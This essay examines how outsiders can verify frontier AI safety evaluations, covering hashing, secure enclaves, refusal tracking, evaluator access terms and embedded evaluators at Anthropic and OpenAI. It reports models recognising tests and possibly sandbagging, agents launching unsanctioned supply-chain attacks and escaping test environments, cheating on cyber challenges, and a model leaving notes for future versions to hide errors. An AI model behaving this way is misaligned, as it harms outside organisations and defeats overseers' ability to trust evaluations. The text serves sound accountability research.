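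Publishing a hash takes almost no effort and reveals nothing hazardous. Readers could also spot an unreported test, because its hash would have no matching result. But the hash proves only that the file existed when the hash was published and has not changed since. The test could still be poor, and the developer could still misreport the score.

Secure hardware could close part of that gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a chip that would hash a model's weights during the evaluation, so others could later check whether the model in use had the same hash. It estimates that this is between one and four years away. *Attestable Audits* (2025) combines hashing and encryption with similar hardware to make safety benchmark results verifiable.

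Trask and colleagues have since tried a related method. They loaded a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and a set of unused test prompts into an enclave, a computer whose chip encrypts everything in its memory. The chip also signs a record of the software it is running, so both sides can check the program before they send anything. The enclave kept the prompts from Google and the model's weights from the testers. Staff from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, an independent group, judged the model's answers.

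This allows both the test and the model to stay secret. The pilot still required some trust, however. Google could not replace all of its private code in time, so the testers accepted software that they could not fully inspect. Google also owned the model, supplied the cloud computer and ran the service that checked the chip's signature, and half of the paper's 30 authors work there. The model was small, and the largest models would need many such machines working together. Trask and colleagues report that the main bottleneck is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, rather than computing power.

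### When a model recognises the test

Even a perfect replication would not show whether the model behaves the same way outside the test. A model that recognises a test and changes its behaviour will probably do so again when someone else repeats it, giving a matching score that is just as misleading as the first.

Models can often detect that they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Berglund and colleagues in which frontier models, when asked, distinguished transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use at rates well above chance. This can make test results better or worse. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has inferred that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

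*SayDo* (2026), which tested models controlling robots in simulated hazardous tasks, gives a sense of how much suspecting a test might change a model's behaviour. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of episodes where its visible reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39 per cent of other episodes. This correlation may not be causal, because the most obviously dangerous tasks may both look like tests and prompt more caution. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" behaviour in an evaluation, then decided that it was probably expected to pour the liquid, and poured it.

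Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested are better evidence. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one in which Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less likely to say it was being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave. But the evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested.

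Testers also cannot simply discard the runs in which a model mentions being tested, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. The rate at which models voice suspicion is therefore only a lower limit on how often they suspect a test. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

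Most of this evidence concerns how a model tends to behave, while biology and cyber tests mainly measure what it can do. The concern with those tests is sandbagging, in which a model recognizes a test and deliberately underperforms. The evidence above does not show that sandbagging is common. Because a model cannot fake a success at breaking into a browser, test recognition is a bigger problem for findings that a model lacks a dangerous capability than for findings that it has one.

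Researchers inside the companies share the concern. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warns that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where models believe nobody is watching. Reading the test transcripts may help, since they sometimes show that a model suspected it was being tested, which can't be seen from its score.

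### When the product changes after the card

A model card describes a product at or shortly before release, but developers keep adjusting its safeguards afterward. Outsiders can measure these changes without special access, as SecureBio does with BioTIER.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 542 prompts written by specialists. A model should refuse 398 of them for ordinary users and answer the other 144, which are harmless, though some come close to dangerous subjects. The study gave each prompt to 52 models ten times. Three smaller AI models judged by majority vote whether each response supplied what the user asked for, but not whether it was accurate.

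Four models first tested in May were given the same test again on 2 July. The table shows the share of hazardous prompts each model refused.

| Model | May | July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9 per cent | 95.0 per cent |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2 per cent | 68.0 per cent |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2 per cent | 52.3 per cent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5 per cent | 73.5 per cent |

Each figure is based on nearly 4,000 responses, and the prompts were the same both times, so chance is unlikely to explain shifts of 12 points or more. In May, all of Gemini's refusals came from the model. By July, almost all came from a separate block in Google's service, which suggests that Google had added or tightened a filter.

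SecureBio now runs the test regularly. In its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3 per cent of the 144 harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7 per cent on 5 November, an increase of about 28 prompts. It refused about 99 per cent of the hazardous prompts both times, so the change looks like an improvement and fits Anthropic's statement, in the card for Mythos 5.2, that it had continued to reduce false positives in its filters.

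Grok 4.7's refusal rate on hazardous prompts fell from 88.5 per cent in early October to about 80 per cent a month later. SecureBio attributes both changes to blocks in the companies' services, not to the models themselves.

A card's findings about ability depend mainly on the weights, so these results do not undermine them. The results do limit how long a reader can rely on the card's findings about safeguards. A researcher who repeats a safeguard test two months after release and gets a different score cannot tell from the score alone whether the card was wrong or the developer has since changed the product. Charnock and colleagues recommend stable access to the same model even after newer versions replace it. To make a safeguard test repeatable, the developer would have to preserve the filters as well as the weights.

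## Testing by outside evaluators before release

Some outside organisations, such as SecureBio, METR and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), test models before release. They work with the developer's permission, so they may get versions without safeguards, early checkpoints and internal documents that other researchers never see. They can also report a problem while the developer still has time to fix it. But the developer decides what they get and when, and sometimes what they may publish.

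### Three kinds of work

An external evaluator can run its own tests on a model, review the methods behind the developer's tests, or review the written argument the developer bases on those results. A company could call any of these external evaluation, but the evaluator checks something different in each case.

| Work | What the evaluator examines | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
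| Running its own tests | The model | Whether the model shows an ability or behaviour under the evaluator's conditions | Whether the developer's scores are accurate |
| Reviewing methods | The developer's test plans and procedures | Whether the tests could have found the danger | Whether the developer followed the plans |
| Reviewing an argument | The developer's written case, sometimes with internal records | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence | Whether the evidence is accurate, unless the reviewer sees the records |

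SecureBio and AISI mostly run their own tests. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5, and it also reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss in October 2025 and parts of Anthropic's written risk reports in 2026.

### The terms of an evaluation

Charnock and colleagues describe an evaluator's position by its access to the model, the information it receives and the time it has. The evaluator's freedom to publish and its financial independence also affect how far readers can rely on the result.

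Evaluators' access to a model ranges from black-box to white-box. With black-box access, they send prompts and read the answers, sometimes along with the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. They may also get a helpful-only variant and the option to switch filters off. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and often the ability to train the model further. With white-box access, evaluators can read and change all of the model's internal states as it runs.

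Deeper access to a model can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who sees only the model's answers would have to ask about 30,000 times to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. A tester who can also see the word probabilities can calculate the chance of that answer directly, but only if they have thought to write it out beforehand.

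A developer can give outside evaluators information about the training data, the set-up that customers will use, its own tests and its safeguards. It may hand over full transcripts or give little more than an assurance. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but the attestation included nothing METR could check.

Outside evaluators often have little time to test a model before release. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo, another external evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 for six weekdays, from 2 to 9 April 2026. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually have to rely on their existing tests because they lack the time to design new ones or rerun those that failed. If testing lasts longer, however, the developer may change the model so much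 in the meantime that the evaluators' version no longer resembles the released one.

If a developer can block evaluators' reports, readers who see five favourable evaluations of its models can't tell whether those were the only five carried out or the best five of ten. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol left readers with this doubt because its terms required OpenAI's communications and legal teams to approve the text.

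An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to avoid findings that might lose it the next contract. METR was not paid to test Opus 5.5, and AISI is part of the British government, but both still need developers to cooperate. In 2025 AISI described its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. An evaluator that takes no money from a company can therefore still lose that company's cooperation by offending it.

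### Levels of access and what they cost

Charnock and colleagues combine access, information and time into three levels. Each includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Main security cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, chain of thought, a helpful-only variant and filters on or off | Outline of training topics; system prompt; statements about internal tests; design and performance of the filters | At least 20 business days | An evaluator could misuse the helpful-only variant |
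| AL2 | Grey-box, with word probabilities, filter responses and further training | Detailed test methods; settings used in the product | At least 20 business days | Evaluators could work out parts of the model's design; leaked filter weaknesses could help attackers |
| AL3 | White-box, with full access to internal states and filters | Full test reports and transcripts; contents of the training data; filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Evaluators could reconstruct some of the model's weights, or in the worst case steal them |

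In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues suggested AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 for cases where the release decision depends on the evaluation. They think developers can clearly provide AL2, because evaluators can use the extra tools through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. OpenAI and Anthropic have already given AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their filters, along with filter scores and lists of known weaknesses. When Charnock and colleagues wrote, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

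The levels are useful terms, but real arrangements often mix them. The 20 business days come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and every example above is shorter, so an evaluator can have AL2 tools but less time than AL1 specifies. Time and tools can't fully replace each other. Three extra weeks of prompting may never reveal a hidden behaviour that a white-box tool could detect, but a team needs time to set up such a tool before it is of much use.

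AISI has since encountered a security risk that comes from the model itself, unlike those in the table, which involve people who leak, steal or misuse something. According to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, AI agents in a cyber evaluation acted against real people and organisations in an incident from 25 to 28 July 2026. AISI found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts at two challenges. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to win over the maintainer of an open-source project. AISI says the attempts failed and that it knows of no real-world harm.

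An evaluator that tests models with their safeguards off therefore needs facilities that can contain them, which small organisations may struggle to afford. In October AISI described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. The incident is a poor reason to keep outsiders away, however, because agents also escaped from OpenAI's own tests in July, and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during its own evaluations.

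### SecureBio and GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest recent case of outside testing changing a product. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October 2026. By 30 October, SecureBio had reported that an early variant with the biological filters off refused only 2.1 per cent of screening-evasion requests. OpenAI supplied updated configurations on 6 November, including one that refused all such requests. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

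SecureBio had 15 weekdays for testing, six of them with the updated configurations. It found the missing refusals in five weekdays, which supports Charnock and colleagues' view that a short evaluation can catch obvious problems. SecureBio already had the test and had run it on earlier models, so it noticed the change immediately.

The production filters hid the problem, so only someone with special access could have found it. OpenAI suggested ways to get the model's best performance but let SecureBio choose the methods.

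SecureBio verified that one layer of protection was nearly absent on this task and that OpenAI's updated variant refused the same requests a few days later. The evidence for the change is strong because SecureBio ran the same test on the same underlying checkpoint both times.

The evidence that OpenAI fixed the wider problem is weaker. By the time of the retest, the company knew which task had exposed the gap, so it could have improved the model's behaviour on that task more than on similar ones. SecureBio would learn more from such a retest if it held back related tasks until after the fix. The retest also doesn't show why the early variant had stopped refusing, so readers don't know whether the next model is likely to have the same fault.

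SecureBio also ran its own tests rather than setting out to check OpenAI's scores. It used its own question sets, tests with AI agents, its BioTIER refusal test and a manual assessment by its virology experts. In one of the agent tests, ReproBAIT, the model has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from scientific papers. The railfree variant achieved between 77.9 and 106.6 per cent of the target performance, so it did better than the published baseline on some tasks. Such results help a reader judge whether OpenAI's High rating is plausible, but they do not show whether OpenAI ran Bio-Probe or its troubleshooting questions correctly, because SecureBio tested different things.

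### Three conclusions about one model

OpenAI, SecureBio and Sequitur Research all tested GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities and disagreed about how much the model had improved. According to thezvi's summary of the model card, OpenAI found little net change, SecureBio found mixed changes and Sequitur found large improvements.

All three could be right, because none of them repeated another's test. OpenAI and SecureBio relied heavily on questions, while Sequitur gave the model weeks' worth of simulated laboratory work. The model could have become much better at completing long projects without knowing much more virology. But GPT-6.2 Astra also did slightly worse than its predecessor on SecureBio's screening task, which weakens this explanation because that task requires a series of actions too.

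Thezvi also suspects sandbagging in the SecureBio results and some of AISI's work. If he is right, Sequitur's task may have avoided the problem because it used harmless organisms, which would make a model less likely to recognize it as a test for dangerous abilities. The tests closest to the real danger would then be the least reliable. However, the scores alone are not enough to distinguish sandbagging from the simpler explanation that the tests measure different skills.

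More access could help settle the disagreement. If Sequitur and SecureBio each ran both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the other's tests, they would find out whether their results differ because of the tasks or because of how each team set up the model. White-box tools might also detect sandbagging. Charnock and colleagues cite researchers who looked for signs of it in the internal activity of open models.

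An outside evaluator that keeps its tests stable can compare models more easily than readers of model cards can, because developers often replace the tests in their cards. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that a launch candidate of that model beat every earlier model on three of four knowledge tests. Together with the mixed results for GPT-6.2, this suggests that progress on such questions has slowed, or that the questions can no longer measure it.

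### The UK institute's tests of OpenAI's models

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release for a different danger, that the model might attack systems outside the limits of its task. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI's technical report, describes a simulation in which a second AI model played the outside world. The second model could return to an earlier point if it made a mistake that Astra noticed. AISI also gave Astra a summary of work it had supposedly already done, so the testers could study its behaviour deep into a long task without running all of it.

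A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target relies on. In AISI's tests, Astra completed one without permission in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5 (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). These percentages are consistent with 48 runs per model. If AISI ran that many, a gap as large as the one between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to allow work only on listed local systems.

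In its model card, OpenAI states that "GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", meaning that it more reliably does what its developers intend. That claim and the attack results can both be accurate if Astra behaves better in most settings and worse in this one. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did, but it sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval. Still, a reader who had only the card would not expect Astra to complete such attacks more than four times as often as its predecessor.

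AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation. A model that suspects it is in a simulation might be more willing to attack because nothing seems real, or it might behave better because it thinks it is being tested. AISI had also switched off the filters that OpenAI uses against cyber misuse, and it says they would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. The 29.2 per cent figure therefore describes the model's tendency under test conditions, not how often the product would attack. AISI published the result on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model, so the first customers could not take it into account.

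AISI also measures what models are able to do, and on 1 December it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra reached their goal in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Both Astra models succeeded every time, so they differ only in time and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Irregular had found no improvement between the two models, but AISI's figures show a difference in speed and cost that a success rate would hide. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report, gives a time of 5 hours 18 minutes and a cost of $50 for GPT-6.2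 Astra. Both figures are far below the median, so they probably describe the fastest run. The report adds that AISI had expected to use the test for several months.

OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter safeguards. That is a fair point about the product, but it does not weaken the finding about the model's ability. AISI's own caveats matter more. No one was monitoring the network or responding to intrusions, AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. The router error shows that outside evaluators also make mistakes, and readers can account for it only because AISI disclosed it.

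In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is another reason to be cautious about success rates. A model can complete a challenge without showing the skill the challenge was meant to test, so someone has to check how the model completed it.

### Reviewing the developer's methods and argument

For gpt-oss, METR reviewed how OpenAI estimated what someone could do with models whose weights anyone can download and modify. Reviewing methods before any results exist can be useful because reviewers can point out a missing tool or weak elicitation while the developer can still fix it. But a sound test plan is little evidence that the resulting scores are accurate, and reviewers have to rely on the developer to follow the plan.

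METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report with access to additional non-public material. Anthropic had argued, based partly on a survey about the use of its models, that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

METR objected that the survey had too few responses, that its questions were too coarse, and that their wording could have influenced the answers. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that a model might greatly speed up AI research before it could automate it fully. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", a mistake that readers of the published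 summary were unlikely to catch.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

This matters for release decisions because a model has no public record to consult before it is released. Anthropic's conclusion turned out to be defensible, but its written case was too weak to justify it. A reader who looked only at the review's verdict on the risk would miss that weakness.

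METR published two versions of its review. The first covered the report as METR originally received it, and the second accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make in the public text. Publishing both is a good way to record a reviewer's influence. If METR had published only the later version, readers would have seen a stronger argument and a milder review, and could not have known how weak the original argument was.

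### What METR disclosed about its pilot

METR gives its most candid account of the pressures on evaluators in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which had a broader scope. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether the companies' own AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down, though it expected that to change substantially within months.

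The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR calls this a meaningful improvement over earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. In other respects the terms still favoured the companies.

Any company could leave the pilot silently until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR names four participants, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth joined and then left when the findings began to look bad. A company that knows it can leave unnoticed also has leverage over the evaluator, even if it never mentions leaving.

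The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR marked a redaction only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that this was a subjective judgement and that some interesting supporting details were removed without any note. Its assurance that no other important material was missing therefore depends on its own judgement, which readers cannot check.

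METR says its need for good working relationships with companies influenced the design of the pilot and smaller decisions during it. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant", and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

An evaluator should leave out claims it cannot defend, so much of this policy is ordinary good editing. But it would be a problem if METR applied a stricter test to criticism than to praise. If an evaluator had ten uncertain observations about a company, five good and five bad, and dropped three of the bad ones, its report would give too favourable an impression even if everything in it were true. Avoiding comparisons also leaves out information a customer or regulator might want, such as which of the four companies monitored its agents best.

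METR stands by its conclusions, and its disclosures are a reason to trust it more than an evaluator that faced the same pressures and said nothing. The disclosures also show that a capable evaluator had to offer generous terms to get access to four leading developers. METR says that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability and that future assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure.

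### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

SecureBio's assessment led to a quick fix. To find out how typical that is, Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Their study, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, identified 1,120 findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a safety hazard under developers' own policies, and 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.

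For 154 of those 179 findings, or 86 per cent, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly documented and attributed to the finding.

The share of serious findings that companies left unaddressed could be much lower than 86 per cent. A company may fix a problem without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the people who found it. Under the study's definition, a fix that only the evaluator reported would count as no response. For example, SecureBio's account of what OpenAI changed in GPT-6.2 would not be enough by itself.

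The result still matters to anyone judging developers from public evidence. An unannounced fix may protect users just as well as an announced one, but outsiders cannot check whether it works or whether the company made it. Companies could correct this with little effort by listing each serious outside finding in the model card, with the action they took or their reason for taking none. Governments and other policymakers seldom responded to the adverse findings either. The study documents policy uptake for 40 of the 211 findings (19 per cent), and only one case involved binding action.

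### Audit Cards and AEF-1

Two proposals address the terms on which evaluators work. In one, Staufer and colleagues (2025) propose that published evaluations come with Audit Cards. These would describe who the evaluators were, what they set out to assess, their methods, the access and resources they had, the integrity of the process, and any review of the work. Casper co-authored both this proposal and the paper on access levels.

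An Audit Card for METR's pilot would record the silent exit, the companies' power to redact and the week's notice before publication. METR volunteered these details, but with a standard form readers could expect them from every evaluator and easily notice a blank entry on payment or publication rights. The card would not improve the terms, though. An evaluator could complete every entry even if it had only two days of black-box access and the company could veto its text.

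AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The standard also recommends that evaluators receive system prompts, information about training, the results of internal tests and known weaknesses, where these are relevant. If customers will be able to train a model further, evaluators should be able to do so too.

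SecureBio follows principles that build on the AEF-1 standard in every assessment, and its full report on GPT-6.2 Astra includes a review against that standard. This gives readers a fixed list to compare with what happened. But SecureBio is reviewing its own work, so the review is strongest on facts that OpenAI could dispute, such as dates and the model variants supplied.

The word "sufficient" leaves much open to negotiation. Charnock and colleagues object that AEF-1 does not specify when an evaluator needs each type of access, and their access levels could help fill that gap. For instance, an evaluator could state that it will not assess whether a model has reached a Critical threshold unless the company provides at least AL2 access and 20 business days. The company would then have to meet those terms or publish its model card without the evaluator's name.

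A single evaluator that insisted on such terms might lose the work to a less demanding rival. If most respected evaluators adopted the same minimum terms, developers would have fewer alternatives, and both sides would spend less time negotiating each contract. AISI has more bargaining power than most evaluators because few other organisations combine government backing with cybersecurity expertise.

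Neither an Audit Card nor a good contract obliges a company to act on what the evaluator finds. Casper and his colleagues therefore use the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance as a model, and recommend formal procedures for access, company responses, fixes and follow-up checks. In the GPT-6.2 case, a follow-up check would mean rerunning SecureBio's test on the released model, along with related tasks that OpenAI had not seen.

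## Evaluators working inside the companies

Evaluators who test a model for a few weeks before release see little of how the company trained it or uses it internally. Embedded evaluation, in which members of an outside organisation work inside the developer with access to its internal systems, records and staff, could fill that gap. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to bring in evaluators with access similar to an employee's. By mid-November the two companies had announced work with six outside organisations, on very different terms.

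### What testing the finished model misses

Some problems arise during training and may leave no obvious trace in the finished model. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began during training to leave instructions advising future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An outsider who could only question the released model would have had little chance of discovering this.

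Companies' internal testing and use of their models can also cause problems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face's systems. Researchers, including some at Apollo Research, have argued that outside evaluators stationed at OpenAI to monitor its testing might have prevented the breach, according to the Albanian-language news report *OpenAI vendos gjashtë vlerësues të Apollo Research brenda kompanisë*.

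An evaluator can prevent an incident only by noticing the danger in time and getting someone to act, and none of the terms described below lets evaluators stop a test. Embedded evaluators are more likely to help establish afterwards what happened. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, an article in *Science*, Holz gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta credit for disclosing that their research models had compromised other organisations' systems, but points out that nobody outside those companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened.

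Another reason to examine more than the finished model is that models may recognize when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which studies whether models deceive their developers, argued in May that outside evaluators need deeper access because of this evaluation awareness. Records of ordinary work inside the company help because an engineer's request to fix some code looks less like a test.

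Much of this material is too sensitive to publish. Apollo Research suggests that an independent organisation could review it and report only the conclusion, which would make the developer's claim more credible without revealing secrets. Apollo concedes that developers will always know more about their own training runs than outsiders can. But detecting deception takes different skills from building models, and an evaluator can spread the cost of those skills if more than one developer cooperates.

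The US government's first attempt at evaluation was the AI safety programme set up in 2023 at NIST, the federal standards agency. In Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful*, someone who helped set it up writes that the programme needed teams working inside and alongside the leading developers but had neither the funding nor the access to provide them.

### Testing named claims

Evaluators with access still need to know what to look for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published on 30 September, proposes that they work through a developer's specific safety claims, try to verify or falsify each one, and report the results publicly. Apollo warns that embedding evaluators may not achieve much if they lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight in decisions.

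OpenAI has since agreed to a pilot along these lines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, writes on the blog cited earlier under his username, thezvi, and quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess. They concern subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developers:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
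3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

One clear case in OpenAI's records would falsify the third claim. Confirming it is much harder, because a lack of recorded attempts is reassuring only if the company would have noticed them, which depends on the fourth claim. A monitoring system that catches half of all attempts would miss all three of three independent attempts about one time in eight. But a model that had learned to hide its reasoning might evade the monitor every time, so three attempts would be no easier to catch than one.

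A fixed list of claims also lets readers see gaps in the evaluation. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the remaining claims, and each will include the questions Apollo could not assess. An evaluator with a vaguer brief could leave out a question that OpenAI had made impossible to answer, and readers would never know it had come up.

The drawback is that the value of the results depends heavily on the wording and scope of each claim. Apollo will assess specific models over agreed periods, so it could confirm all four claims while a model outside the agreement misbehaved. A company could also agree to tests of only the claims it feels surest about. To prevent this, evaluators would need a say in choosing the claims, and would have to publish any the company refused to let them test.

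### What the agreements allow

In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It also named the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes a three-tier system. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier, which adds employee-like access.

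OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The closest comparison is between METR's terms at Anthropic and Apollo's terms at OpenAI.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods |
| Duration | Under way by 15 October 2026 | Four months |
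| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk assessors; no customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, test results and monitoring records; OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
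| Staff to interview | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded subjects | OpenAI chooses; Apollo may suggest people |
| Redaction | Only in narrow categories set in advance; METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain how redactions limit its conclusions |
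| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports; Apollo must confirm what employees tell it independently or get OpenAI's formal attestation |

METR has the stronger right because it can tell readers that a redaction was unjustified, while Apollo can explain how a redaction affected its own conclusions. Apollo's right is still useful, because a reader who learns that OpenAI removed the main evidence for a conclusion can treat that conclusion as an attestation instead of a finding that the public can check.

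The attestation rule has a good purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. But it also gives OpenAI some control over what Apollo can publish from interviews. Apollo can limit that control by reporting when OpenAI declines to attest to something.

The other arrangements are narrower or less clearly defined.

| Arrangement | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow reviews; SecureBio specialises in biosecurity | Anthropic must approve publication |
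| Accenture at Anthropic | Safety practices | Anthropic pays for the work |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful attempts; a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access; the agreement on the monitoring test is preliminary |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Access only to models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
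| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment. This could make OpenAI's models safer, but an organisation that helps to build a model is poorly placed to judge it independently. Mowshowitz thinks the work looks a lot like a contract for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. That refusal suggests some independence.

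The new terms are more open than those of a pilot that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, ran at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the building. The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page private report and agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. The researchers could not disclose the redactions. OpenAI said it had fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes.

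Such terms may still have made OpenAI safer, because its engineers could read all 61 pages. They were much less useful to the public. If an evaluator can't disclose redactions, readers can't tell whether a summary is short because the researchers found little or because the company removed a lot. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

### The dispute over "employee-like access"

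Critics object that OpenAI's November terms fall well short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. She says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee approaches Apollo's team and OpenAI has not approved that employee, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

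That last rule could do the most harm. An employee who doubts a safety test may be the person an evaluator needs to hear from, but may stay silent if a manager will find out. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance. But they can only ask for people they know about, so this does little for someone who wants to raise a concern quietly.

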